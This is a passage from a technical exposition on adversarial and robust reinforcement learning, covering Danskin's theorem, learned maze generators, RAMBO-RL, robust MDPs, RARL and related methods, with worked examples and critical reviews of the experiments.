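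A theorem that Danskin proved in the 1960s covers both cases. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, gives the exact statement. Let $\phi$ range over a compact set, for example network weights within fixed bounds, and let $J$ be continuous and have a continuous gradient in $\theta$. Write $\Phi^*(\theta)$ for the set of best responses to $\theta$. Then the rate at which $h$ changes as $\theta$ moves in direction $d$ is

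$$h'(\theta; d) = \max_{\phi\in\Phi^*(\theta)} \big\langle \nabla_\theta J(\phi,\theta),\, d\big\rangle .$$

The right-hand side contains no derivative of the agent's response. If there is only one best response $\phi^*$, and $J$ also has a continuous gradient in $\phi$ over a convex set, then $h$ has an ordinary gradient, $\nabla h(\theta) = \nabla_\theta J(\phi^*,\theta)$. The transition gradient estimates this gradient when the agent is optimal. The textbook adds that machine-learning papers often use the name "Danskin's theorem" for a later version by Bertsekas, which requires $J$ to be concave in $\phi$. The return of a neural network policy isn't concave in its weights, so a designer of levels can't rely on that version.

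In the two-route game, the environment blocks the left route with probability $q$, and an adapted agent earns $h(q) = \max(q, 1-q)$. At $q = 0.3$, the agent's best response is to go left, which earns $1-q$. The slope with the agent held fixed is therefore −1, the same as the slope of $h$, so the environment correctly raises $q$.

At $q = 0.5$ both routes are equally good. If the agent goes left, the slope with the agent held fixed is still −1, so the environment raises $q$ again, and the retrained agent goes right and earns more than before. If the agent goes right, the environment lowers $q$, and the retrained agent goes left and also earns more. Danskin's formula gives $h' = \max(-1, 1) = 1$ for an increase in $q$ and the same for a decrease. The return of an adapted agent therefore rises either way, so the environment should stay at $q = 0.5$, but it can't determine this from a single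 best response.

Researchers who train image classifiers to resist manipulated images ran into the same problem. Their inner side searches for the most damaging change to an image, and the outer side adjusts the classifier. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), an influential paper in this field, includes a corollary of Danskin's theorem under which the gradient at one inner optimum, if it isn't zero, always gives the outer side a way to improve. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gives a counterexample in which following that gradient makes the worst case worse, however small the step. The corrected direction it proposes raised robustness faster early in training on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, and was more stable. The usual method still did better on networks with a common combination of layers,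 and Latorre et al. write that current theory can't explain why.

Ties matter only if the tied policies respond differently to a change in the environment. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, so they all give the same slope. Two equally short routes through a maze can give different slopes, because a wall may block only one of them.

A half-trained agent causes a different error. Let $q = 0.7$ in the two-route game. A trained agent goes right and earns 0.7, the slope is +1, and the environment should lower $q$. But an agent that still goes left nine times out of ten gives a slope of $1 - 2\times 0.9 = -0.8$, so the environment raises $q$ instead. At $q = 1$ the half-trained agent earns only 0.1. The environment has exploited the agent's current habit, but the resulting level is the easiest possible one for a trained agent, which would earn 1.

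The update can also stall. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the inner side should maximise $\max(x,0)^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. The best choice is $x = 1$, but the function is flat for every negative $x$. If the inner search stops at a negative $x$, the outer side receives a gradient of zero and cannot move.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply when the inner problem is only approximately solved, but reports that the training generally works well, at least against the kind of manipulation used in training. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of the theorem that uses approximate optimisers throughout. A common remedy, used in *Solving a Class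 of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (2019), is to take many inner steps before each outer one. Wang, Xu and colleagues allow a rough inner solution at first, then multiply the permitted error by $\gamma$ or less each round. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the permitted error falls below a tenth of its starting value within 22 rounds.

In the robust learner's order, the environment is the inner side, and the agent needs the gradient of its own worst-case return. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zou, 2022) studies an adversary that, with a small probability $R$ at each step, can send the agent to any state. The adversary always picks the state with the lowest value, so the worst-case return can have a kink where two states tie for lowest. The paper derives a sub-gradient, a generalised gradient that still exists at kinks, and proves that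 it equals the ordinary gradient almost everywhere. It also identifies a mistake in an earlier derivation by Russel and others, which ignored the worst environment's dependence on the policy and so used ordinary action values instead of worst-case ones. Danskin's theorem lets the agent hold the worst environment fixed during one step, but the values in the formula must come from that environment.

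### Soft walls

Zhang and colleagues tested the transition gradient on the five-by-five maze with soft walls, using a convolutional network to produce the transition probabilities. In one run, the opponent was an agent that always finds the best policy for any layout. In another, it was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates $Q(s,a)$. They gave the DQN the whole map and its own position as input and trained it to be optimal after every change to the environment.

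When the blocking probabilities total 1 and no cell can have more than 0.5, the provably best layout puts 0.5 on each of the two cells beside the start or each of the two beside the exit.

Entering a cell with blocking probability $b$ takes $1/(1-b)$ attempts on average, so a soft wall adds $b/(1-b)$ steps on average. This delay grows faster than $b$. A wall of 0.25 adds a third of a step and a wall of 0.5 adds a whole one, so concentrating the budget on fewer walls delays the agent more than spreading it out. When $b$ is at most 0.5, the average delay is at most $2b$ steps.

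Two eight-step routes, one along the top and right edges of the grid and one along the left and bottom edges, share only the start and the exit. Together their walls add up to at most 1, so one of the routes has walls adding up to at most 0.5, and that route takes at most $2\times 0.5 = 1$ extra step. No layout can therefore make an optimal agent take more than nine steps on average. Two walls of 0.5 beside the start reach this limit, because every route has to pass one of them. Spreading the budget evenly over the 24 cells other than the exit would add only 0.3 steps, and dividing it among the three cells of the next diagonal would add half a step.

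The transition gradient found one of the two best layouts against both agents, despite the tie that these layouts create. An agent that always leaves the start eastwards never encounters the southern wall. With the agent held fixed, the environment would therefore gain by moving that wall to another cell on the eastern route, but after retraining the agent would go south.

This is a small test with a known answer, and the environment faced an optimal or fully trained agent at every step, as the theory requires. The test confirms that the gradient works under those conditions, but it didn't cover environments with thousands of parameters or agents that are still learning.

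### Building a level piece by piece

The transition gradient needs probabilities that can change a little at a time, which rules out ordinary walls. For these, Zhang and colleagues train a generator $\mu_w$ with weights $w$, which produces whole levels at random. Instead of adjusting a maze, they adjust the probabilities with which the generator produces different mazes:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu_w}\big[J(\phi^*,\theta)\big].$$

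Suppose a generator decides only whether to place one wall, and places it with probability $u = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The agent needs ten steps with the wall and eight without it, and each step gives a reward of −1. The expected return is $-8-2u$, which changes smoothly with $w$ even though each maze either has the wall or doesn't. At $u = 0.5$ the slope with respect to $w$ is −0.5, and a descent step of size 1 raises $u$ to about 0.62.

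For a full maze the generator works in sequence. A level is a list of elements $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_N$, and the generator chooses them one after another. Its state is the part of the level it has built so far, and its action is the next element. In the maze, a network receives the unfinished map and outputs either the position of another wall or a signal to stop. The generator gets no reward until the level is complete. Then the agent plays the level, and the generator's reward is the negative of the agent's average return. This too is a Markov decision process, so the policy gradient applies again:

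$$\nabla_w\, \mathbb{E}[J] = \mathbb{E}\Big[J(\phi^*,\theta)\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\nabla_w\log\mu_w(x_{k+1}\,|\,x_1,\ldots,x_k)\Big].$$

Building a level one element at a time makes rules easy to enforce. The generator can choose an element only if a valid level is still possible afterward, so it can never place a wall that would seal off the exit. If the generator explores enough and its network is flexible enough, it can still produce every valid level.

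The drawback is that the generator gets a much weaker signal than the transition gradient. The transition gradient uses the value of each state the agent lands in, which helps identify the transition that hurt the agent. The generator gets one number for the whole maze. If it places twelve walls and the agent takes two steps longer, all twelve placements receive the same credit, and it takes many more mazes to separate the walls that mattered from the rest. Zhang and colleagues note that the generator also works for continuous environments but is less efficient there than the direct gradient.

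### Four agents, four kinds of maze

They ran the generator on grids from 5×5 to 8×8 against the four agents described earlier. The neural network among these agents was another DQN, which they deliberately limited so that it would make mistakes.

Snapshots from the eight-by-eight grid show how the generator developed its different kinds of maze. Against the optimal agent, it first placed isolated walls, then gradually linked them into the long corridor. Against the depth-first searcher, it closed off an area and then widened it, shaping it to suit the searcher's fixed order of directions (east, south, north, west). Against the wall follower, it adjusted the walls step by step until they zigzagged.

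The generator improved quickly and then levelled off when trained against the optimal agent, the depth-first searcher or the wall follower, but its learning curve against the DQN was erratic. Zhang and colleagues explain that the DQN was still improving, so its results were a poor guide to how hard a maze was, and a sudden improvement could temporarily reverse the generator's progress. They suggest training the DQN adequately in every round.

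The experiment supports only limited conclusions. The depth-first searcher and the wall follower never learn, and the optimal agent adapts perfectly and at once, so in all three cases the generator optimises a fixed objective. Only the DQN run has two sides that both learn, as in most later work, and it is the one that didn't settle smoothly. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare their generator with genetic algorithms, which they name as the established search method for game levels. The experiment is evidence that a generator can learn to exploit an agent, but not that it does so more efficiently than a simple search would.

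### Turning a learned model against the agent

The transition gradient later proved useful in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded transitions. One approach is to train a model of the environment on the recordings and let the agent practise in it. The model is unreliable where there are few recordings, and the agent tends to exploit errors in its favour.

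Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, made the model itself the adversary. Their model is a set of neural networks that predict a distribution over the next state and the reward, $\hat T_\theta(s',r|s,a)$. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \hat T_\theta(s',r|s,a)\big].$$

The reward stays in the formula this time because the model chooses it along with the next state. $Q(s,a)$ is a baseline, like the 0.5 in the worked example, and makes the estimate less noisy. Rigter and colleagues describe the model as an adversarial policy whose state is the pair $(s,a)$ and whose action is the next state and reward. This is the dual process again. The values come from the network the agent already trains, so the adversary doesn't need a separate value network.

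Left to this gradient, the model would simply make everything go badly for the agent. Rigter and colleagues therefore minimise

$$\lambda V \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log \hat T_\theta(s',r|s,a)\big],$$

where the second term rewards the model for predicting the recorded transitions. The weight $\lambda$ is tiny, 0.0003 in the adversarial runs. Where there are recordings, the data term dominates and the model stays accurate. Elsewhere only the adversarial term is at work, and the model becomes pessimistic. An agent trained in it learns to avoid actions that the recordings say little about.

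Training starts by fitting the model to the data. In each later round, the agent practises in the model in runs of two or five steps that start from recorded states. The agent then updates its policy, and the model takes its adversarial steps. Neither side reaches a best response between rounds, so Danskin's theorem doesn't apply to the procedure. The guarantees that Rigter and colleagues cite, including that the worst-case value with high probability doesn't exceed the true value, apply to an exact solution of the underlying problem.

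RAMBO was tested on twelve datasets from three simulated walking and hopping robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Its total was 826, against 773 for the best earlier method. Without the adversarial updates, the total fell to 694, and the average per dataset fell from 69 to 58. The comparison somewhat overstates RAMBO's performance, because its score on each dataset is the best of three settings, chosen by testing in the real simulator. When a rule chose the setting without such tests, the total was 785, still well above the version without an adversary.

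On some datasets the adversary didn't help, and the best of the three settings was $\lambda = 0$, which removes it. On recordings that included expert behaviour, most of the other methods did better than RAMBO. In a set of maze tasks for a four-legged robot, RAMBO scored a total of 67, while the best method, which uses no model, scored 378. Rigter and colleagues suspect that model-based methods are too aggressive in these mazes and run into walls.

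The RAMBO paper also discusses why gradual pessimism might help. In a toy problem with a single decision, a method that is pessimistic from the start created false peaks in the estimated values, and the policy could get stuck on them. RAMBO starts with an optimistic model and gradually makes it more pessimistic. Over 20 runs, RAMBO scored 1.49 on average, compared with 1.41 for the other method.

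### Differentiating through the simulator

All the gradients so far use the score-function method, which treats the next state as a random draw and measures how its probability changes with $\theta$. This method works even if the simulator's inner workings are unknown. If the simulator is a differentiable program, one can instead differentiate the next state itself with respect to $\theta$. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* calls this the pathwise method and recommends it wherever it is available, because its estimates vary less.

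The score-function estimate can be much noisier than the pathwise estimate. For example, suppose a gust of strength $\theta$ pushes an object from $s$ to $s' = s + \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, and the value of a position is the position itself, $V(s') = s'$. The true slope of the expected value with respect to $\theta$ is 1, and the pathwise estimate is 1 for every sample. The score-function estimate is $s'\varepsilon/\sigma$, which also averages 1, but with $s+\theta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ its standard deviation is about 10. Averaging about 10,000 samples would reduce the standard error to 0.1.

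Over a whole episode the effects accumulate. A simulator typically advances in small time steps, $s_k = s_{k-1} + \delta\, h(s_{k-1},\theta)$, where $h$ contains both the physics and the agent's reactions. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{ds_k}{d\theta} = \frac{ds_{k-1}}{d\theta} + \delta\Big(\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}\,\frac{ds_{k-1}}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}\Big).$$

The agent's weights stay fixed in this calculation, but a gust that moves the robot still changes the agent's next actions.

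Software can compute such derivatives automatically by working backwards through the simulation. The simplest method stores every intermediate state, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Storing only some states and recomputing the others saves memory. The derivatives are exact for the stepwise simulation, but not necessarily for the continuous motion it approximates. Another method derives an equation for the gradient in continuous time and solves it backwards. This needs less memory but introduces errors when reconstructing earlier states. In a comparison cited by the textbook on a problem with a known solution, differentiating the stepwise simulation generally did better.

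The pathwise method suits an adversary that controls wind, mass or friction in a smooth simulator. It doesn't work for placing hard walls, because the agent's path doesn't change smoothly when a wall is added. A maze designer therefore still needs a generator or some other form of search.

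## What changes when the adversary acts at every time step?

A maze generator finishes before the agent takes its first step, but an adversary that pushes a robot throughout the episode can fit each push to the robot's current position. This can make it far more damaging than an adversary that has the same pushes available but must choose them all in advance.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with two states and an agent that has no decisions to make. The agent starts in the first state and gets a reward of 1 for every step that leaves it in the same state. The adversary has two options, which send the agent to the first or second state from wherever it is. If the adversary must use the same mixture of the two for the whole episode, its best mixture with a discount factor of 0.9 uses the first option about 47 per cent of the time, and the agent's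 expected discounted reward is about 5. If the adversary can choose again at every step, it always sends the agent to the other state, so the agent collects nothing.

### The robust Bellman equation

A robust Markov decision process has a set of permitted transition functions instead of a single one, and the agent looks for the policy that does best in the worst case over that set. Satia and Lave published the first paper on the model in 1973, and researchers have studied it actively since the mid-2000s.

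Let $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ be the set of distributions that the adversary may use for the next state when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value of each state then satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

This is the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it, with a minimum added. Because of the minimum, the agent picks the action whose worst permitted outcome is best. Dynamic programming solves the equation from any starting guess for $V$, and each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

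Take a single state in which the agent earns 1 at every step, after which the episode ends with probability $c$. With a discount of 0.9,

$$V = 1 + 0.9\,(1-c)\,V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{1}{1-0.9\,(1-c)} .$$

If $c = 0.1$, the state's value is 5.26. If the adversary can choose any $c$ from 0.1 to 0.3, it chooses 0.3 every time and the value falls to 2.70. Starting from a guess of 0, the repeated calculation gives 1, then 1.63, then 2.03, and reaches 2.68 after ten rounds. The worst-case $c$ depends on the reward. If the agent lost 1 at every step instead, the adversary would choose $c = 0.1$ to prolong the episode, and the value would be −5.26.

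The agent may also have a second, more cautious action that earns only 0.8 but keeps the chance of ending between 0.1 and 0.15. Its worst case is worth $0.8/(1-0.9\times0.85)$, or 3.40, so a robust agent prefers it. If the chance of ending turns out to be 0.1 for both actions, the caution was unnecessary, and the agent collects 4.21, a fifth less than the 5.26 the other action would have brought.

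### Why the adversary's choices must be separate

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action. This is valid only if the adversary can choose the transitions for each state and action independently, a condition called sa-rectangularity. The name comes from geometry, where a rectangle contains every combination of a permitted x-coordinate and a permitted y-coordinate. An sa-rectangular set similarly contains every combination of the transitions permitted for each state and action.

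In the two-route game, the environment blocks exactly one route, so blocking the left opens the right. An sa-rectangular adversary can block whichever route the agent takes, so the agent earns nothing. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, requires the adversary's choices to be independent only between states, so its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. The two-route game meets this condition, and an agent that tosses a coin still earns 1/2 on average.

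An s-rectangular problem still has a robust Bellman equation, but each state becomes a small matrix game, as in Shapley's proof, and the agent may have to randomise. The optimal probabilities can be irrational even in tiny problems. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, where the best policy chooses the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73.

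*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) explains that researchers developed the weaker conditions because sa-rectangularity can make policies too cautious. For example, a robot has one mass, but a rectangular adversary can choose the worst mass for each situation, such as heavy when the robot climbs and light when it brakes, so the agent prepares for a robot that couldn't exist.

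If we keep the link between states, the calculation becomes much harder because the adversary can no longer minimise the agent's return separately in each state. The mass that does most harm in one state may help the agent in another, so the adversary has to find a single mass that is bad for the agent over the whole trajectory.

A proof that Grand-Clément adapts from Joel Goh and coauthors shows how hard this can get. A traveller moves among $n$ towns joined by one-way roads. He makes no decisions and earns 1 whenever he is in his home town. The adversary sets the probability that he takes each road. The probabilities of the roads leaving a town must add up to 1, as always, but so must those of the roads entering it, so the adversary can't choose the probabilities for each town independently.

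The adversary lowers the traveller's return by keeping the traveller away from home. Under the two rules, the average trip back home can't take more than $n$ steps. The return is lowest if every trip takes exactly $n$ steps, which is possible only if the roads allow a tour that visits every town once. The return is then $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, or 2.44 for five towns and a discount of 0.9. Computing the worst-case return would therefore show whether such a tour exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* adds that even approximating the worst case is NP-hard in general.

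The proof concerns a single fixed policy. Finding the best policy raises further problems, because that policy may need memory and may depend on the distribution of starting states. Grand-Clément also shows that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that avoids these problems for every choice of rewards.

Letting the adversary act at every step also avoids these difficulties, provided it sees the current state before it chooses. It can set friction high now and low a moment later, so requiring friction to be the same everywhere no longer constrains it. Grand-Clément proves that the problem is then equivalent to an s-rectangular one, or to an sa-rectangular one if the adversary also sees the agent's action. There is then always an optimal policy that needs no memory, as in the repeated two-route game when the block can move between visits.

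In the two-room example, each of the adversary's options moved the agent to the same place from both rooms. A rectangular adversary could choose a separate rule for each room, sending the agent from the first to the second and from the second to the first. It could then keep the agent's reward at zero without ever changing these rules. A step-by-step adversary is therefore harsher than an unknown but constant mass, though easier to analyse.

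### RARL: pushing a robot at every step

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the method of Pinto and colleagues, adds an adversary to a physics simulator. At each time step, the agent and the adversary both observe the state and choose their actions. The agent moves the robot's joints, while the adversary applies forces to chosen parts of the robot's body.

An exact method would have to solve a small game at every state it encounters, at a cost that grows exponentially with the number of actions. RARL trains two neural networks in turn instead:

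1. Hold the adversary fixed, run a batch of episodes and update the agent. Repeat for a set number of updates.
2. Hold the agent fixed, run new episodes and update the adversary in the same way.
3. Return to the first step.

The agent and the adversary both use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far one update can change a policy. Neither trains to a best response, so the procedure is not guaranteed to find the solution to the game, and it can fail to converge even in simple linear systems. The adversary has to keep learning because otherwise the agent could adapt to one fixed pattern of pushes and remain vulnerable to others.

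The designer controls robustness by capping the adversary's force. Pinto and colleagues aim to raise the average return in the worst few per cent of conditions, a quantity known as conditional value at risk, but they set the force cap instead of choosing that percentage directly. With a cap of zero, RARL is ordinary training. As the cap rises, the agent trains on worse and worse episodes. If it rises too far, learning becomes unstable, and in the extreme case the agent can't do the task at all. The link between force and percentage is an intuition, and no formula converts one into the other, so the designer has to find a suitable cap by trial.

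The designer also decides where the forces act, and can use knowledge of the robot's weak points to choose. Pinto and colleagues ran experiments on six tasks in the MuJoCo simulator and trained 50 policies per task with different random seeds. The baseline was TRPO without an adversary. The table gives the return of each method's best policy, tested without any disturbance.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Baseline | RARL |
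|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | centre of the pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |
| Ant | all four feet | 5299 ± 91 | 5482 ± 28 |

When no adversary is present, RARL's best policies outperform the baseline's on only three of six tasks, by 7 per cent on HalfCheetah, 8 per cent on Walker2d and 3 per cent on Ant. They tie on the pendulum and score about 1 per cent lower on Swimmer and Hopper. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that RARL outperforms the baseline even without an adversary.

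The abstract's claim fits the averages better. Across all 50 policies, RARL had the higher mean return on each of the four tasks for which Pinto and colleagues plot learning curves, including Swimmer and Hopper. On Hopper, its results also varied much less from run to run, which suggests that its advantage there came from having fewer bad runs rather than a better best run. Reducing bad runs is useful in itself, because on hard tasks such as Walker2d only a small fraction of ordinary training runs produce a stable walk.

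### Changing the mass and the friction

The tests most relevant to RARL's purpose changed the robot after training. Pinto and colleagues trained the RARL and baseline policies with standard values, such as a torso mass of 6.36 for HalfCheetah, then tested them with other masses, from about 3 to 8 for HalfCheetah. RARL's policies kept more of their return as the mass moved away from its training value. The same happened with friction, where the baseline's return fell sharply. When mass and friction varied together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL did better for most combinations.

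RARL's adversary only applied forces and never altered a mass or a friction coefficient, so the results support the idea that an agent trained against pushes also learns to cope with errors nobody modelled. But the baseline trained without any disturbance, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a learned adversary from the benefit of being pushed at all.

Another test trained a new adversary against each finished policy, much as Littman had trained challengers for his soccer players. RARL's policies again did better than the baseline, which is less surprising because they had trained against the same kind of opponent.

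The adversary's behaviour was also easy to interpret. When the cart was still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up to stay under the pole, which could take it off the end of its track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down to recover. Against Hopper, the adversary held the robot back while it was in the air. When the robot's foot touched the ground, the adversary pushed upwards to reduce friction.

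### Interfering with the agent's own actions

RARL needs a simulator that allows forces to be applied at chosen points. Tessler and colleagues avoided this requirement by letting the adversary interfere with the agent's actions. One of their two adversaries takes over with probability $\alpha$, which imitates a sudden shove. The other blends its action into the agent's, which imitates a constant force or a robot heavier than expected. The designer only has to set $\alpha$, not list the ways the environment might differ.

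The adversary that takes over also gives a robust Markov decision process. If $P^{\pi}$ and $P^{\bar\pi}$ are the transitions produced by the agent's and the adversary's policies, the result is

$$(1-\alpha)\,P^{\pi} + \alpha\, P^{\bar\pi},$$

and the set of all such mixtures is rectangular. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023), which studies the same adversary, relates it to sets defined by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. An adversary that takes over with probability 0.1 can't move the transition probabilities by more than 0.1 on this measure. The price of this simplicity is that the adversary can only do harm that some action could do. It can't make a foot slip if no movement of the joints has that effect.

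For small problems, Tessler and colleagues proved that an iterative procedure converges to the equilibrium value against the adversary that takes over. In each round, the agent computes its best response and the adversary moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its improved policy. The error shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$ per round. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is 0.9 for a full step ($\eta = 1$) and 0.99 for $\eta = 0.1$.

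Their deep version replaces the exact best response with a few gradient steps, so the proof no longer applies. It builds on DDPG, a method that trains a network to output a single action for each state. They tuned it on Hopper with five seeds per setting and tested the trained policies without an adversary, on masses not included in training. The best values of $\alpha$ for the adversary that takes over were between 0.1 and 0.15. Results with the blending adversary were more erratic, and slight changes to its settings could change them radically.

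Using settings chosen on Hopper, both versions beat ordinary DDPG in most of the other MuJoCo tasks, with and without disturbances. The clearest failure was InvertedPendulum, where the agent trained against the adversary that takes over did worse than one trained ordinarily. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for Hopper may not suit a pendulum, or that an adversary of that strength prevents the agent from balancing the pole.

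Two further experiments make the gains harder to explain. In one, the agent collected its data without interference but was still updated as if an adversary were present. The blending version kept most of its advantage, so disturbances during data collection contributed little to it. The version in which the adversary takes over lost its advantage. In the other experiment, that version had beaten the baseline even without the random noise that DDPG normally needs for exploration. Part of its benefit may therefore come from the adversary forcing the agent to try unfamiliar actions.

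The other experiment changed which side learned faster. Performance fell when the adversary got more updates than the agent, although in theory the order of moves makes no difference against the adversary that takes over. The drop may be because the agent had fewer updates in that run, but the faster adversary may also have driven training towards a poor solution.

### When the worst case needs no training

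Some adversaries are simple enough that the agent can calculate their best move directly. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, use the same adversary as in their policy gradient paper, which sends the agent to the lowest-valued state with probability $\rho$ at each step. Written for rewards, their robust version of Q-learning is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,Q(s,a) + \beta\,\Big[r + \gamma(1-\rho)\,V(s') + \gamma\rho\,\min_x V(x)\Big],$$

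where $\beta$ is the step size and $V(s)$ is the highest $Q$ value in state $s$. Suppose the reward is 1, the agent lands in a state worth 5, and the worst state is worth 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the update aims for 4.6, where ordinary Q-learning would aim for 5.5. The agent needs only data from the undisturbed environment, because the formula supplies the adversary's part. Wang and Zou proved that the method converges to the correct robust values, and that it needs only a constant factor more data than ordinary Q-learning.

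Robust Q-learning collected more reward than a version of RARL on Taxi, a small grid game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, and its results varied less. The RARL adversary learned which state to send the taxi to, and its choice took effect with probability $\rho$. After each round of training, the robust Q-learning agent and the RARL agent both played in an environment that sometimes sent them to the worst state.

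The test suited robust Q-learning because the disturbance was exactly the kind its formula assumes, while the RARL adversary had to learn by trial and error what the formula computes directly. Both agents also stored their values in tables, but a walking robot has infinitely many possible states, so no algorithm can find the worst one by checking each in turn. The result shows that an exact worst case beats a learned one in a small problem where both are possible, but it is weak evidence about RARL in the problems it was designed for.

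### Keeping the adversary in check

Recent work keeps RARL's basic structure and changes how the adversary learns or what it optimises. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same alternating scheme to small aircraft and trains with PPO, a simpler successor to TRPO. The paper argues for a learned adversary on the grounds that training against random disturbances often takes a lot of data to produce a robust controller.

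A common difficulty is that the adversary learns faster than the agent, and its disturbances then become too aggressive for the agent to learn from. Researchers have responded with populations of adversaries and with noisy Langevin updates, among other methods. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) changes the adversary's goal to the ratio

$$\frac{\text{total cost to the agent}}{\text{total squared size of the disturbance}} .$$

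The adversary's score is the number of points the agent loses divided by the square of the push's size. A push of size 1 that makes the agent lose 4 points scores 4, while a push of size 2 that makes it lose 10 scores only 2.5. The score therefore favors small, well-aimed disturbances. Morimoto and Doya's disturber was also penalized for the square of its force, but a designer had to set the weight of that penalty, and this ratio needs no such weight.

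RACER, the method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, is another variant of RARL. The paper evaluates each finished agent on four MuJoCo tasks by training a new adversary against it, which is a stricter test than random noise. RACER's robustness improved noticeably faster than its competitors' during the first 50 to 80 iterations. The experiment used five seeds, compared with 50 in the original RARL study.

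### What robustness costs in ordinary conditions

RARL and Tessler's method often improved returns even without disturbances, but stronger adversaries can lower them. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained agents with PPO against an adversary that slightly falsifies the agent's observations at every step. The test differs from RARL's because the robot's body and surroundings stay the same, but both adversaries act throughout the episode and try to minimise the return.

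Each cell of the table gives the return in ordinary conditions, followed by the lowest average return under six kinds of attack.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Strongest adversary | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 5024 / 2825 |

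Training against the strongest adversary prevented the worst failures, but it cut the ordinary return by 32 to 72 per cent. In the one-state example, such a loss was unavoidable because the cautious action earned less. Li and colleagues argue that it is avoidable in their setting. Their theory allows only falsified observations that don't change which action is best, so the best policy in ordinary conditions is also the best under attack. If they are right, the agents lost return because training failed to find that policy.

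The proposed explanation is that a strong adversary greatly lowers the performance of fragile policies. To get from a poor but robust policy to a good one, training may have to pass through policies that do better in ordinary conditions but are easy to attack. Performance would rise along this route without the adversary, but with it, performance falls before it rises, so gradient training stops at the poor policy. In a toy problem with two states, about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor solution in this way.

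BARPO, the proposed remedy, uses a milder adversary, which searches for the false observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities, even if another would do more damage. This alone raised ordinary returns by 75 to 156 per cent over training with the strongest adversary, and also improved worst-case results. The version in the table also mixes in some ordinary training. In ordinary conditions, it matched or beat plain PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but its return was 4 per cent lower on HalfCheetah and 7 per cent lower on Ant. An older method, SA-PPO, kept almost all of the ordinary return on Ant (5367), but its worst result under attack was lower than BARPO's (2355 compared with 2825).

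## Why does a minimax adversary make tasks impossible, and does regret prevent it?

Pinto and colleagues capped their adversary's force, and Zhang and colleagues stopped their generator from sealing off the exit. They needed these limits because the surest way to lower an agent's return is to make its task impossible. Suppose an adversary can choose among three levels:

| Level | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret |
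|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimax adversary minimises the agent's return, so it picks the impossible level. Regret is the best return achievable in a level minus the return the agent gets there. An adversary that maximises regret picks the hard level, where the agent's regret is 0.7. The impossible level has zero regret because even the best policy would fail there.

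### Why an impossible level teaches nothing

In a maze with a sealed exit, every route earns the same reward, 0, so the policy gradient is zero and the agent's policy doesn't change. If the agent also loses points for collisions, it may learn to avoid walls, but it still can't learn to reach the exit.

A very hard level can be almost as useless for training as an impossible one. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and a single weight $w$ sets the agent's success rate in a solvable level through $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The slope of the expected return with respect to $w$ is then $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time but only about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

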